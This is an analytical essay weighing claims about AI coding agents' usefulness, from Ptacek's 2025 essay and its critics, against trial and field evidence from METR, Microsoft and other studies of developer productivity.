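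Reviewers do more than look for bugs. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the programmer David Poll, who says review answers the question "Should this be part of my product?" A feature can work perfectly and the team still may not want to maintain it for years. Someone has to decide whether to include it, but they may not need to read every line to do so.

Ptacek is right that developers answer for the code they merge, whoever or whatever wrote it. If an invoice page exposes customers' data, the company can't blame the model. One developer in the survey by Huang and colleagues reviews all agent-written code for this reason. But people can be accountable for code they haven't read, as Centaur's designers were for each other's work, if they have good grounds to trust it. Reading the code is one way to get those grounds, and it is still the most realistic way for most teams with ordinary tests.

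Thorough automated testing can replace much of the reading, but someone still has to understand what the program must do. A randomized test could quickly find the faulty access rule in the invoicing program, but first someone has to specify that customers may see only their own invoices.

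## Were the skeptics judging outdated tools?

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Ptacek dismisses failed attempts from "6 months ago," which puts his cutoff in early December 2024. He therefore dismisses quite recent experience, as well as that of people who had tried the autocomplete tools of 2023.

He also claims that LLMs would remain the second most important development of his career even if all progress stopped that day. This claim is about the tools available in June 2025, so later releases cannot make it true.

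The tools had changed during those six months. A programmer who gave up on Copilot at Christmas, before it had an agent mode, had probably never seen it run a test. But Ptacek's evidence that the new tools work well is mostly testimony, and one of his best first-hand examples involves a chat model, GPT-4o, rather than an agent. While responding to an incident, he gave it server logs, and within seconds it identified corrupted disk metadata on a machine his team had been complaining about for months. OpenAI had first released GPT-4o a year earlier, so a skeptic could have done something similar in 2024.

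### An argument that never expires

The best reply to this part of the essay is Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a very rude and often funny blog post. Ludicity accepts that the tools might have improved so quickly that skepticism was right six months earlier and wrong by June, then asks, "But then why did people sound exactly the same six months ago?" If enthusiasts were just as sure about tools they now consider inadequate, their confidence is weak evidence that the current tools are good. Enthusiasts could also tell disappointed users at any date that they had tried outdated tools.

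Glyph had run into the same thing. When he got a bad result from a free model, people told him to use a paid one, and when a chatbot failed, they told him to use an agent. He asked which configuration would ever entitle him to a general conclusion. (He also called his own analysis "hopelessly negatively biased".)

This is a good objection to "try the newer version" as an all-purpose reply, but it doesn't show that the newer version is no better. People who have given that reply five times may be right the fifth time, and the only way to find out is to measure how well the newer version works.

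Ludicity also objects to Ptacek's use of the friend who was "sipping rocket fuel" and whose colleagues seemed to be standing still. Ptacek vouches for him because he has no reason to lie. Ludicity replies that sincere people can still be wrong because they are confused or excited. Ludicity had spoken to more than 150 professionals in about a year, and by Ludicity's account some of the programmers among them were impressively fast, but never because of AI.

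Ludicity's acquaintances who did use AI had mixed results. Nat Bennett's assistant fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after a couple of sentences of instruction, but also made "an insane decision about exceptions". Stefan Prandl's agent tried for five hours to repair some unit tests and failed. After watching videos of people working with agents, Ludicity thought agents would be useful for a good number of tedious problems. This is fairly close to Ptacek's case, which rests on the claim that most code is tedious.

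Bjarnason, in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, takes the point about self-deception much further. He is a web developer who has written a book on the risks of generative AI, and he gives four reasons not to trust one's own experiments with it:

- The tools set off biases that cloud a user's judgment. Their results are volatile and their harms uneven, as with drugs, so nobody can work out the wider effects from personal use.
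- Research on software productivity is very poor, and most of it is marketing.
- So many institutions have bought into the AI bubble that everyone is biased, or works for someone who is.
- People who only half understand a technology rely on their peers and on authorities, who in this case are probably wrong.

Bjarnason's first reason is strong, but it applies equally to skeptics. A programmer who tries an agent twice, hates it and gives up has also run an experiment on himself. Bjarnason's second and third reasons are too broad. He says we have to assume the bubble affects every study, which would rule out any evidence that could change someone's mind, including the trial that best supports his first reason.

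### The METR trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Its participants were therefore using tools from the period Ptacek considered current.

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features. The study randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used the chat or the agent in most of the tasks where AI was allowed.

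The researchers measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At 19%, a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

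The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. So Ptacek's friend may well have been honest in his remark about rocket fuel, but his impression is poor evidence of how fast he was working.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

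Only 44% of these people had used Cursor before, so a defender of Ptacek could answer that they didn't know how to use agents. However, those who had used it were slowed down about as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Learning to use agents well may take longer than that. Ronacher attributes his "astonishingly positive" results to learning over time how to use the tools.

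The trial covers experts working on large, old projects they know well, which is about the hardest setting for an AI to help in. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Even the older tools seem to have helped many programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three field experiments in which companies gave randomly selected developers an autocomplete assistant. Across 4,867 developers, completed tasks rose by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But the experiments counted pull requests, which a developer can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance.

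One participant in METR's trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, a skeptical essay from January 2026, still cites it to argue that enthusiasts can't judge their own productivity. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, but this use of the result is still reasonable because new models don't make people better at estimating their own speed.

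### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

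METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. A growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

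Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 83, or by about 25%. If the developer doesn't submit the tenth task, the experiment records a reduction of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. The participant quoted above had already held back important or daunting tasks in the first trial, so the earlier figure may have the same bias to a lesser degree. It had also become harder to time the work, because developers often did something else while an agent ran.

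Better tools probably had a lot to do with the difference between the earlier 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% speedup. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, they had more practice by then, and they may have chosen different tasks. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Microsoft's rollout

Much larger numbers come from Microsoft, which offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers engineers who were using either agent in the week of 5 January. It compares the number of pull requests they merged with an estimate of what they would have merged without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who never used either one. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged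 24.0% more than the estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

The engineers weren't assigned at random, and people who rush to try a new tool may differ from those who don't. As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened in October 2025, before it really did. The method then gave a difference of −1.1%, close to the zero expected when nothing has changed. The gain also lasted, at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error.

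These engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the 24% is roughly what the newer agents added on top of those older tools. That is a much bigger gain than Agarwal and colleagues found in open-source projects that had already used AI editors.

The study didn't measure quality, and a merged pull request may be small or badly written. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

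Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. These estimates support quite well Ptacek's claim that people who had tried only autocomplete had missed the more important tool.

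Much less of the gain reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that it shrank sharply between commits and releases, and that four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no more total usage. They attribute this to the human steps in between. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. At that value, more AI-written code is of limited use unless people also do more of the remaining work.

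The wider literature is mostly positive about AI assistants, but less so when researchers use objective measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and classified 167 reported effects on productivity. Of these, 63.5% were positive, 22.8% neutral and 10.2% negative. The positive share was 71.1% for measures based on perception and 54.5% for objective ones. Some questionnaires make it almost impossible to report a negative effect. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse. The review counts the direction of effects, not their size, and combines different kinds of assistants, so it doesn't establish how good the agents of 2026 are.

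### Did managers impose the tools?

Glyph believed in 2025 that most people would not bother with AI tools unless executives forced them to. Ronacher had seen the opposite at Sentry, a software company, where employees were paying for AI tools before the company funded them. Management noticed only when the invoices piled up in expense claims. He also knew of people elsewhere who hid their use from employers that were trying to prevent it.

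Both things happened, but the later evidence favors Ronacher. METR's participants were working on their own open-source projects, where no executive could order them to use AI, and many refused to give it up. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager had recently used it, and 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether people copied their colleagues or simply resembled them, and engineers may sometimes treat a manager's example as an order.

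Voluntary use doesn't prove that a tool saves time. Many of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, and some said it made the work take less effort. That is a good reason to use a tool, but Ptacek's friend gave a different one.

### November 2025 and the role of the model

Many programmers say coding agents became dependable in November 2025. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, says that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" that month, meaning that he could use one every day without spending most of his time fixing stupid mistakes. The best model changed five times in November, ending with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also singles out Opus 4.5, together with the Claude Code harness.

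Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI founding member who coined the term vibe coding, changed his mind around this time. According to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), he called the hype about agents exaggerated in October but was writing about a phase shift by late January.

These are again personal impressions, with the same weaknesses as before. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave busy people a chance to try the new models, so some may have noticed improvements in December that they could have noticed earlier. Willison admits he got carried away over the holidays and started several ambitious projects that he later quietly retired. In the Hacker News discussion of *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, one user wondered how much of the inflection was marketing, because the latest models still struggled to build him a game. Still, METR's and Microsoft's figures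 suggest something improved between early 2025 and early 2026.

The improvement counts against Ptacek's claim that the build and test tools around an agent matter more than the model. Willison attributes the November gains to a year of reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic. In this training, a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests, and successful attempts make similar behavior more likely. The companies did much of the training with their own harnesses, so the gains don't come from the model alone. Still, a developer would have benefited without changing a project's build or tests.

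METR's first trial also counts against the claim. The projects were mature and had very high standards for contributions, so they presumably had better tests and linters than most. By Ptacek's reasoning, agents should have done well there, but the developers got slower.

Ptacek's claim is still good practical advice, because developers can improve their own tests right away but have to wait for a better model. Harnesses may matter too. At Microsoft, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that Copilot CLI may fit the company's way of working better, or that engineers may have used the two tools for different jobs. But Ptacek's claim is mostly wrong as an explanation of why agents improved so much after June 2025. He was right that compilers and tests are important, but much of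 their contribution came during training.

### What a skeptic could believe, then and now

In June 2025, a skeptic who had used only autocomplete had no good basis for dismissing agents, which could already do real work. In their paper on METR's trial, Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without help often got the core of a task right on several of the trial's projects, though they left out documentation and tests. But it was reasonable to doubt that agents would make experts faster in their own mature code, and the trial supported that doubt a month later. Ptacek was right that the tools had changed but much too confident about the value of the change. His "halt today" claim may be true of his own career, but nobody had shown that it held for programmers in general.

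By December 2026, it is no longer reasonable to think that coding agents are useless to professional programmers, but it is reasonable to think that people overestimate how much time they save and that the gain in finished software is much smaller than the gain in code. Even this view needs regular checking, because Microsoft's data end in April 2026. In May, Ptacek wrote on Hacker News that security researchers had seen a "big inflection point" that spring, and in November Willison published a post called *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Measurements from two dates support the argument this time, though Ludicity could fairly point out that it has been renewed again.

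Bjarnason has not changed his mind. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), he says that the technology's fundamental problems are roughly what they were four years ago and that it is useful only for a narrow set of purposes. He puts the hoped-for benefit at 5% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft study even if merged pull requests exaggerate the gain. But most of his case concerns insecure software, damage to education, and abusive images in training data and output, none of which trials of programming speed measure. A person can reject LLMs on those grounds and still agree with Ptacek that they work.
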